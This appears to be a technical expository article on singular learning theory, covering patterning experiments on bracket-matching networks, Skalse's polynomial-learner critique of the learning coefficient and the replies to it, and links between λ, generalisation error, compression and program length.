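All 270 networks classified at least 99% of validation strings correctly, but most followed neither rule closely on the test strings. Only three rejected every test string. Eighteen one-layer networks accepted test strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. This shortcut would fail on many training strings, so these networks must have classified training strings in some other way.

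Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data could also move a network's test score by more than 0.9. Networks that settled on Nested often did so long after they had fit the training strings. Weight decay favoured Equal-Count in networks with one or three layers but Nested in those with two. Li and colleagues concluded from this that which rule is simplest depends on the training settings.

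### Choosing strings to shift λ

Wang and Murfet's method, patterning, starts from a desired change inside a network and finds a change in the training data that should produce it. They first tried it on the small language model whose training stages Hoogland and colleagues had mapped. When they ignored the loss on tokens that the induction circuit helps to predict, the circuit barely formed. When they gave those tokens four times their normal weight, it formed earlier. Almost any theory of learning would predict this, because training pushes a network less strongly towards a circuit that lowers the loss less.

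The bracket experiment is more demanding, since both rules already classify every training string correctly. The researchers sampled weights around a trained network with SGLD and calculated, for each string x, a quantity called its susceptibility:

χ_x = −Cov(L, ℓ_x − L).

Here ℓ_x is the loss on x, L is the average loss, and the covariance is taken over the sampled weights. Wang and Murfet interpret a positive value to mean that more copies of x in the training data would raise λ for that network's solution.

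They then solved for the smallest change to the data that would lower λ for one rule and raise it equally for the other. If the two rules' susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large overall, each string's weight should change in proportion to the difference between its two susceptibilities. To favour Nested, one adds strings that raise Equal-Count's λ more than Nested's.

The researchers measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 random training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' networks. They averaged over the three networks with the highest test scores (all about 0.91) for Nested, and the three with the lowest (0.111, 0.001 and 0.000) for Equal-Count. Among the strings with the largest gaps between the two averages, they found two recognisable types, and they wrote programs to generate more of each.

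An "almost nested" string is a properly nested one followed by two extra closing brackets, such as `(())))` in the table above. Adding these should raise λ for Nested. In an "almost equal" string, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, and the running total is below zero for at least as long as it is above zero. Adding these should raise λ for Equal-Count.

For the first new dataset, Wang and Murfet replaced 36,600 of the rejected training strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost-nested strings. For the second, they removed 67,100 and added four copies each of 19,000 almost-equal strings. These changes are large, although the method is based on infinitesimal ones. Among 100,000 randomly generated strings, only about 500 are almost nested and 3,700 almost equal, so the first dataset contains roughly 70 times as many almost-nested strings as before, and the second roughly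 20 times as many almost-equal strings.

### The effect on λ and on training

To check the effect on λ, the researchers estimated λ for 15 of the original three-layer networks on each of the three datasets. They then trained 100 new networks on each dataset, combining ten sets of starting weights with ten orderings of the data.

| Training data | Change in estimated λ | Mean test score of new networks |
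|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Large rise for Nested, negligible for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Fall for both, much larger for Nested | 0.497 |

On the original data, most new networks learned Equal-Count and some learned Nested. With more almost-nested strings, all 100 learned Equal-Count. With more almost-equal strings, the balance moved towards Nested. For this last case, Wang and Murfet give the mean score, 0.497, rather than the share of networks that learned each rule. That mean does not imply an even split, because many networks in this task reject only some of the test strings.

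In both cases, training moved towards the rule whose λ had fallen relative to the other's. But the almost-equal strings lowered λ for both rules, when they were supposed to raise it for Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet suggest the change may have been too large for their linear approximation.

The definition of susceptibility may be another reason. Susceptibility measures how the average of the *old* loss changes when the sampler uses the new data, whereas the λ for the new data depends on the new loss. Suppose extra copies of a string change the excess loss from w² to 2w². λ stays at 1/2, but the samples move closer to the minimum and the average of w² halves, so the susceptibility would wrongly indicate a fall in λ.

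The researchers plotted their λ estimates but didn't state a typical value for either rule or say which rule had the lower λ on the original data. The experiment therefore tests whether the learned rule changes along with the rules' relative λ, but it doesn't establish the more basic prediction that most networks learn the rule with the lower λ.

### Did λ cause the change?

If the two losses are zero, as the argument assumes, adding copies of strings cannot change the theoretical λ. When a network fits every string perfectly, moving its weights can only raise the loss on each string or leave it unchanged. Suppose each string's share of the new data is between half and twice its old share. The excess loss at every nearby weight setting is then also between half and twice what it was. The region with excess loss below ε on the new data therefore contains the old region for ε/2 and lies inside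 the old region for 2ε. The volumes of both old regions shrink with the same exponent λ as ε falls, so the volume of the new region does too. The same reasoning works for any finite factor, including 70, because both kinds of added string could already occur in the original distribution.

The change was in the SGLD estimate, which depends on ordinary curvature here, as it did in the billion-parameter model. With Wang and Murfet's settings (nβ = 100 and γ = 500), a direction in which the loss is μw²/2 contributes 0.25 to the estimate when μ = 5 and 0.33 when μ = 10, although its true contribution to λ is 1/2 in both cases. Adding strings that make the loss steeper around a solution can therefore raise its estimated λ.

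A Bayesian explanation is still possible after this correction. Doubling the steepness in one direction narrows the valley by a factor of √2 and adds 0.35 to the free energy, so doubling it in a thousand directions adds about 350. The posterior could then move strongly towards the other rule. But this change is in the O(1) term, while the tie-break prediction is about the term that grows as λ log n. If the losses are not zero, reweighting the data can change λ, but the two rules may then no longer tie.

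The almost-nested strings could have broken the tie through the networks' loss rather than their λ. They make up only about 0.25% of the original data, so a network could misclassify all of them and still pass the 99% accuracy threshold. In the new dataset they make up about 18%. Nearly all of the Nested networks follow Nested imperfectly, so they might have a noticeably higher loss on it than networks that count brackets.

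The new strings may also have made one rule faster to learn. In an almost-nested string, the running total falls below zero only at the last two brackets, which gives a network little signal for learning to detect such falls. An almost-equal string spends much longer below zero. Both types can end at −2, so they are about equally hard for a network that only compares totals. The added strings therefore favour Equal-Count in the first dataset and Nested in the second. This matches the results, and the explanation doesn't involve a posterior. In the Markov-chain task, Gibson and colleagues changed which solution networks learned first by changing learning speed alone.

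Gradient noise is another possible explanation. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, 2026) studies linear networks that can compute the same function in many ways, all with equal population loss. SGD reproducibly favoured some of these ways over others, depending on the noise in the labels. Arditi's explanation is that the noise effectively adds an "entropic" term to the loss. New training strings change both the gradient noise and the estimated λ.

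The only comparison group is the 100 networks trained on the original data, which is enough to show that changing the data altered the outcome, but not that λ was the reason. The new datasets also contain fewer distinct rejected strings, so a better control would replace the same number of strings with random ones, repeated equally often. Another control would add strings that look just as difficult but have no susceptibility gap. Rescaling the gradients of the components that carry out each rule, while keeping the data fixed, could separate the effect of λ from that of learning speed.

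A later application of patterning has a control of this kind, though it does not test λ. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reweighted the training data of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores chatbot answers and tends to favour long ones, to target its losses on parts of a benchmark. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on comparisons where style pointed to the wrong answer, and fell by 14.0 points where it pointed to the right one. Weights based only on answer length did worse, overcorrecting the bias and reducing accuracy much more on a second benchmark. Susceptibilities therefore contain useful information about which data to change, regardless of why networks learn one bracket rule rather than the other.

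### Which rule is general, and what a prediction would need

Nested and Equal-Count are both general rules, since each applies to strings of any length without storing examples. A person checking brackets in a formula or a computer program would call Nested correct, but nothing in the training data makes it the better generalisation, and the test score treats it as correct only by convention. If Equal-Count had a lower λ than Nested, that would fit the idea that low λ marks a general algorithm, but the lower λ would not identify the rule people want.

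The extra check suggests that Nested has the higher λ. Checking only that the running total stays above zero is not enough, because `(()(` passes that check but both rules reject it. But λ also depends on how an architecture encodes a function, so counting the steps in each rule does not show which has the lower λ.

To predict the outcome before training, a researcher would need an example of each rule in the same architecture, built by hand or trained on data that separate the rules. Wang and Murfet chose their strings from the training distribution, but used test scores on the excluded strings to identify which networks followed which rule. The researcher would then have to estimate both λ values at the same sampler settings, check that the losses are close enough, and allow for other solutions, such as networks that fall back on the first symbol.

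Even then, a forecast based on λ alone would be far more lopsided than the results of ordinary training. If the λ values differed by 1, the posterior odds at n = 200,000 would be 200,000 to 1, ignoring the constants. For the odds to be as low as two to one, the values would have to be within 0.06 of each other, a much smaller difference than the sampler can reliably measure in networks of this size. The variation between runs on identical data suggests that the starting weights and the order of examples often determine which rule a network learns, so a useful forecast would also have to account for how often each starting point leads to each rule.

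## A polynomial learner and the dispute over what a low learning coefficient explains

Some popular accounts of singular learning theory treat the learning coefficient, λ, as the reason neural networks generalise. In these accounts, the posterior favours solutions with low λ, which have few effective parameters and therefore compute simple functions, and simple functions do well on new data. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepted Watanabe's theorems but objected to the step from low λ to a simple function. He illustrated the objection with a learner that fits polynomials, and several people who work on the theory replied.

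### Fifteen parameters for five coefficients

Skalse's learner has 15 parameters and computes

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

It can represent any polynomial of degree four or less. Suppose it sees one data point, x = 1 and y = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse considers the constant 1 the most sensible guess, but argues that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged. The learner would then prefer complicated functions. Reversing the order of the products gives

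f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴,

which by the same reasoning prefers simple ones. Watanabe's theorems apply equally to both learners, so Skalse concludes that they cannot explain why one learner generalises well and the other badly. Something else must explain it, namely the prior and the map from parameters to functions.

### What λ is for these learners

The learning coefficients turn out not to differ in the way that Skalse assumed. Suppose first that the inputs take at least five different values, enough to determine all five coefficients, and that the outputs have Gaussian noise. The appendix to *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* verifies the theorem's conditions for polynomial models of this kind. If the true coefficients are c₄ to c₀, the excess loss lies between two constant multiples of

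(θ₁ − c₄)² + (θ₂θ₃ − c₃)² + … + (θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅ − c₀)².

Two losses related in this way have the same λ and m. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) also uses this standard rule. No two terms share a parameter, so their learning coefficients add.

If a coefficient is nonzero, so are all its factors. Their product behaves like a single ordinary parameter, and its term contributes 1/2 to λ. If the coefficient is zero, its term is a product of squares such as θ₂²θ₃². By the product rule, the term contributes the smallest of the factors' values, which is also 1/2. So λ = 5/2 for every polynomial, under either map.

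Only the multiplicity m differs. A product of k parameters raises m by k − 1 at the most singular setting, where all the factors of a zero coefficient are zero.

| True function | λ | m, Skalse's map | m, reversed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 | 7 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 | 8 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 | 9 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 | 11 |
| All five coefficients nonzero | 5/2 | 1 | 1 |

Counting directions gives the same λ. Each coefficient constrains one direction, so at a typical setting ten of the 15 directions remain free, whichever polynomial the learner represents.

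Skalse had originally posted the reversed map as the one that favours complicated functions. A commenter objected that under this map the other 14 parameters could vary without changing the constant solution, which therefore had by far the lowest λ. Skalse agreed and swapped the parameters. But those 14 parameters can't all vary at once. When θ₂ and θ₃ are both zero, changing either one alone doesn't affect the function, but changing both does. Under each map, x⁴ and 1 have the same λ.

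With Skalse's single data point, the multiplicity also does not distinguish the solutions. The loss is (s − 1)², where s is the sum of the five products. Because θ₁ is a term by itself in s, s always changes at the same rate with θ₁, so the solutions form a smooth surface where λ = 1/2 and m = 1 everywhere. Adding data at x = −1, the only other real input where 1 and x⁴ agree, does not separate these two polynomials either. The table compares the multiplicities of polynomials that the data already distinguish.

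Skalse's learner still prefers x⁴, for a reason that λ does not capture. If each parameter has a uniform prior between −2 and 2, a product of five parameters is within 0.1 of zero about 32% of the time, but within 0.1 of 1 only about 2% of the time. For a single parameter, both probabilities are 5%. The share of parameter space whose coefficients are all within 0.1 of those of x⁴ is therefore about 17 times the share for the constant 1. Since both functions fit the data point, the posterior odds stay near 17 to 1 in favor of x⁴ however often the learner sees that point. Under the reversed map, the odds are near 17 to 1 in favor of the constant 1.

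The example therefore supports Skalse's conclusion better than his argument for it. The prior and the parameter map determine which function this learner prefers, but they do so through the O(1) term of the free energy.

A smaller model can repair the argument about λ. Let

f(x) = w₁²w₂ + (x − 1)(w₁x³ + w₂),

and let all the data be at x = 1, where the true output is 0 plus noise. The second part vanishes there, so the excess loss is proportional to w₁⁴w₂², the same valley as in Larsson's analysis of noise. Where w₁ = 0, the functions are straight lines, multiples of x − 1, and λ = 1/4. Where w₂ = 0, they are multiples of x⁴ − x³, and λ = 1/2. The tie-break prediction therefore favours the lines. Now exchange w₁ and w₂ in the last bracket only. The loss is unchanged, but the multiples of x⁴ − x³ now have λ = 1/4 and the lines have 1/2. The theorem holds for both models, so it cannot by itself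 imply that low λ goes with simple functions.

Skalse also questions whether points where valleys cross would dominate the posterior in ReLU networks, whose loss is not analytic. His example is the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero on both axes. The region with loss below ε is a cross whose arms have constant width 2ε, so the share of the region in the square where they meet goes to zero as ε shrinks. For the analytic loss x²y², the crossing does dominate because of its higher multiplicity, but only by a factor of log n.

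### The replies

In his first reply, Daniel Murfet left open which polynomial had the lower λ, but accepted that one could build a model in which an intuitively simpler function has the higher value. He did not see this as a failure of the theory. He thinks the learning coefficient and Kolmogorov complexity are related but not the same. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a function on some universal machine, so it measures how much information it takes to specify the function from scratch. The learning coefficient measures how much more information it takes to make a nearly correct parameter setting slightly more accurate, within one particular model.

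Murfet then separated two questions that people often merge. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all, given that classical criteria such as Schwarz's penalise every parameter. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, apart from doubts about the infinite-data limit, the finite variance condition and the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, when many overparameterised models do not. He said the theory is far from answering this because it has few of the facts about neural networks that an answer would need.

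Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism, and later added a note to his post recommending Murfet's comment. Murfet acknowledged that some expository writing had misled readers, and said he had met people who believed the second question was settled. They still disagreed about research strategy. Murfet values the theory because it reduces the question about neural networks to why natural data give them low loss and low λ, while Skalse would rather study the parameter map directly.

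Another commenter called the polynomial example pathological because its symmetries are the same everywhere. For example, doubling θ₂ and halving θ₃ leaves the learner's function unchanged, whatever that function is. The objection is correct about λ, but the settings with θ₂θ₃ = 0 form two crossing sheets instead of one smooth curved sheet, which causes the differences in multiplicity.

The commenter also contrasted the polynomial learner with neural networks. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a hidden unit switches on. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears, and the hidden kink can move along the line without changing the function until it meets the next one. Functions with fewer visible kinks leave more of this freedom, which lowers λ. Skalse agreed that low λ probably goes with simplicity in neural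 networks, but he said this is an additional assumption about their parameter map and argued that anyone who makes it no longer needs the theory's machinery.

A professor at the University of Amsterdam questioned Skalse's claim that the theory abstracts away from the parameter map, because λ depends on that map by definition. Both positions are partly right. In the two-parameter model, swapping two parameters in one bracket reassigned the values of λ, so λ does depend on the map. But finding out which functions get the low values requires examining each map.

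Skalse's own explanation has two parts. First, a neural network with random parameters produces a given function with a probability of very roughly 2^(−K), where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, so a function with a description ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as likely. Second, SGD behaves roughly like random sampling from the parameters that fit the data, and experiments by Mingard and colleagues give this some support. One commenter answered that the first part doesn't single out neural networks either, because any parameter map with a short description must give most complex functions a small share of its parameter space, including the map used in ordinary polynomial fitting. Neither Skalse's explanation nor singular learning theory explains why neural networks give a small share to so few useful simple functions, which is the harder question.

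### What the λ/n law covers

The theory does contain a theorem about generalisation. A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. Its generalisation error G_n is the extra loss it expects on one new example, compared with predicting from the true distribution. The probability that the learner gives to example n + 1 is Z_(n+1)/Z_n, so its loss on that example is the increase in free energy, F_(n+1) − F_n. The term λ log n grows by about λ/n when n increases by one, which suggests the law

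E[G_n] = λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n) + smaller terms.

*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures* (2022) gives this form for a model that can represent the true distribution. If the model cannot, the form also includes its smallest achievable excess loss, as in Watanabe's 2024 review. The form holds under the same conditions as the free energy formula, including finite variance. The expectation is an average over possible datasets.

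For the polynomial learner, λ/n is 2.5/n whatever the true polynomial, the same as for ordinary regression with five coefficients. To leading order, the ten surplus parameters add nothing to the error, although Schwarz's criterion would penalise all 15. This is the kind of answer Murfet has in mind for his first question. It also contradicts Skalse's expectation that the learner would generalise worse than one without surplus parameters, at least when n is large. At n = 1,000, the leading term of the error is 0.0025. Including the multiplicity under Skalse's map lowers the error to about 0.0011 if the truth is x⁴ and 0.0016 if it is the constant 1. These figures are only rough, because the correction for x⁴ removes more than half of the leading term, so the remaining terms probably matter too.

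Skalse was asking about much smaller samples, and the law doesn't predict how a learner with one data point will perform. He adds that learning from large samples was never the mystery. Classical learning theory already guarantees that a learner that minimises its training error needs at most on the order of d/ε² examples to come within ε of the best available error rate, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the model can produce. One commenter replied that such guarantees are far looser than what networks achieve in practice. The λ/n law is sharper for large samples, because it gives the average error for a given truth instead of a bound on the worst case.

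The law also applies to the average over the posterior, whereas a trained network is a single parameter setting. For one setting drawn at random from the posterior, Murfet's comment gives an error of (λ + ν)/n above the minimum loss, where ν, the singular fluctuation, depends on how much the loss on individual examples varies across the posterior. In a regular model, λ and ν both equal d/2, so a single draw has twice the excess error of the average. In a singular model, ν can differ from λ, so a low λ alone does not guarantee a low error for a single network.

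Most importantly, as in modular addition, the law covers only new examples from the training distribution. If that distribution contains only x = 1, the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all generalise perfectly in the theorem's sense, yet at x = 2 they give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Two networks can likewise perform equally well on the training set, compute their answers in different ways and generalise differently, as the bracket networks did. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that, because of this, ordinary testing cannot establish that a widely deployed system is safe.

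### λ as a code length

The learning coefficient has a more literal connection with simplicity, through data compression. Urdshals and colleagues set it out in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. A sender wants to transmit n observations to a receiver who has the same model. The sender first transmits a choice of parameters to some precision, then the data in a code that is efficient if that choice is right. Higher precision lengthens the first part of the message, and lower precision lengthens the second. The best compromise is a tolerance proportional to 1/n. Singling out the parameters within that tolerance costs the logarithm of the total volume divided by V(1/n), the same volume that appears in the free energy. If the model can represent the true distribution, the excess over a code that uses the true distribution itself is

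λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

For λ = 100, m = 1 and a million observations, the leading term is about 2,000 bits. For a regular model with 10,000 parameters, it would be about 100,000 bits.

The code gives short messages to distributions that occupy a large volume of the model's parameter space. Urdshals and colleagues stress that these distributions are simple according to the model's own bias. The message doesn't describe the architecture, because the receiver already has it. A different architecture would have a different code, in which another distribution might have the shortest message.

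The paper also relates λ to practical compression, in which engineers round each parameter to one of a limited number of values. If a rounding cell must have no more volume than the region of loss within ε, the bits needed per parameter are about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

With a million parameters, λ = 100,000 and ε = 1/1,024, that is one bit per parameter, compared with five for a regular model. But comparing volumes does not guarantee that a cell fits inside the region. Suppose one of two parameters must be accurate to √ε and the other is free, so λ = 1/2. The formula allows cells of width ε^(1/4), which is too coarse for the first parameter. Rounding both parameters equally takes twice as many bits as the formula predicts, because the free parameter does not reduce the precision the other needs.

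To test the relationship, the researchers rounded the weights of Pythia models at many training checkpoints and found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. This number rose linearly with the estimated λ over a large range of checkpoints, with an R² of 0.98, though the fits leave out some checkpoints. The formula predicts that the number of bits, the logarithm of the number of levels, rises linearly with λ, so the result agrees with it only roughly. Both quantities also rise during training, so they would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. The experiment gives good evidence that estimated λ tracks how much disturbance a network's weights can tolerate, but it does not test whether networks with low λ compute simpler functions.

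### Short programs and robust ones

Murfet had warned in *Simple versus Short* (2024) that the familiar link between low free energy and short descriptions holds only for regular models. His counterexample uses computer programs as the parameters of a statistical model. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) made this possible by replacing each symbol of a program with a probability distribution over symbols. A universal machine samples from that distribution each time it reads the symbol. An ordinary program is then a point in a continuous space, and λ measures how fast its output degrades as reading errors become possible.

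If the machine misreads one bit of the code with probability ε, and a single misreading spoils the output, then the probability of a wrong answer is ε. The loss grows as ε², so the bit contributes 1/2 to λ. If the program instead runs three times and takes a majority vote, it fails only when at least two runs go wrong, which has a probability of about 3ε². The loss then grows as ε⁴, so the bit contributes only 1/4. Murfet's general bound is that a bit contributes at most 1/(s + 2) if the program tolerates s misreadings of it. Here s = 1, so the bound is 1/3.

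In an invented example, a program has 100 bits, each of which matters for a different input, so λ = 50. A second program adds 20 bits of code to run the first one three times and take the majority vote. The original bits now contribute 25 to λ and the new ones at most 10, so λ is at most 35. The second program is longer and slower and gives the same answers, but a Bayesian learner would increasingly favour it. Murfet notes that nobody knows whether neural network training also favours error correction. He suggests that "backup heads", attention heads that take over when another head fails, are a possible sign that it does.

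In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) developed this into a general correspondence between programs and geometry. For each bit of code and each input, they count the patterns of reading errors that make the output wrong. The loss curves upwards in every direction around a program exactly when these counts are linearly independent across bits, so that each bit affects the computation in its own way. They argue that typical programs are far from meeting this condition. Two algorithms that compute the same function can have different geometry, and the posterior can then assign more probability to one than the other.

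So λ depends on how a model encodes a function in its parameters. Each attention head, for example, compares positions in a text using a d × d matrix. Varadarajan and colleagues calculate λ for this matrix when the network stores it as the product of two thinner matrices with k columns each. If the matrix has the full rank k, and every change to it affects the predictions, then λ = (2dk − k²)/2. With d = 64 and k = 8, λ is 480. A network that stored all 4,096 entries of the same matrix separately would make identical predictions but have λ = 2,048. Some redundancies don't change λ, such as the freedom to swap two hidden units without changing the function. A swap only produces another copy of the same solution, which multiplies the volume by a constant.

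A solution can therefore be simple for its architecture without being a short program, and neither property makes it general. In the second version of the two-parameter model, x⁴ − x³ has the lower λ, while x − 1 has the shorter formula. They agree at x = 1, so data there can't show which is right, if either is, but at x = 2 they give 8 and 1. The growth of λ with width in real networks trained on modular addition is a milder case, because the wider networks had also learned the rule.

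### A bound for unfamiliar inputs

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, tries to connect these ideas through algorithmic information theory, the study of learning by weighing up all possible programs. He wants a guarantee that covers unfamiliar inputs, such as pictures of animals indoors for a classifier trained on pictures taken outdoors. He considers a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over a network's parameters and picks any setting w\* as a reference. Over N examples from any source, the learner's total expected loss in bits is at most

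(total loss of w\*) + C + Nε.

Here C is the number of bits needed to single out the parameters whose log-probabilities match those of w\* to within ε on every possible input. If C is 1,000 and ε is 0.001, the learner's total loss over 100,000 examples is at most 1,100 bits higher than the reference network's.

C is defined similarly to V(ε), the volume behind λ, but more strictly. C excludes networks that fail badly on inputs that are rare in the training distribution or absent from it, while V(ε) includes them as long as their *average* loss on that distribution is low. Bushnaq expects that if C has its own version of a learning coefficient, that coefficient will be at least as large as λ, but how much larger is an open question.

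The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. The learner could incur most of its 1,100 bits of loss as soon as the indoor pictures begin. The learner also keeps updating on the correct labels, so the bound does not apply to a network that stops learning before deployment.

Bushnaq then asks when a uniform prior over parameters behaves like a uniform prior over programs. He expects that a universal machine can imitate any network, with a penalty for describing its architecture. The converse would mean that a network predicts about as well as any short, fast program, apart from a fixed penalty for emulating the machine that runs it. He thinks this is probably false for parameter maps in general, because his definition of a network includes families of polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials acts much like one over programs. The converse might hold for transformers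 that write out intermediate steps, which can simulate a computer with limited time and memory, but he has not managed to prove it. A proof would require that the parameters a program does not need never disturb the computation, whatever their values, and he found that hard to arrange in a transformer.
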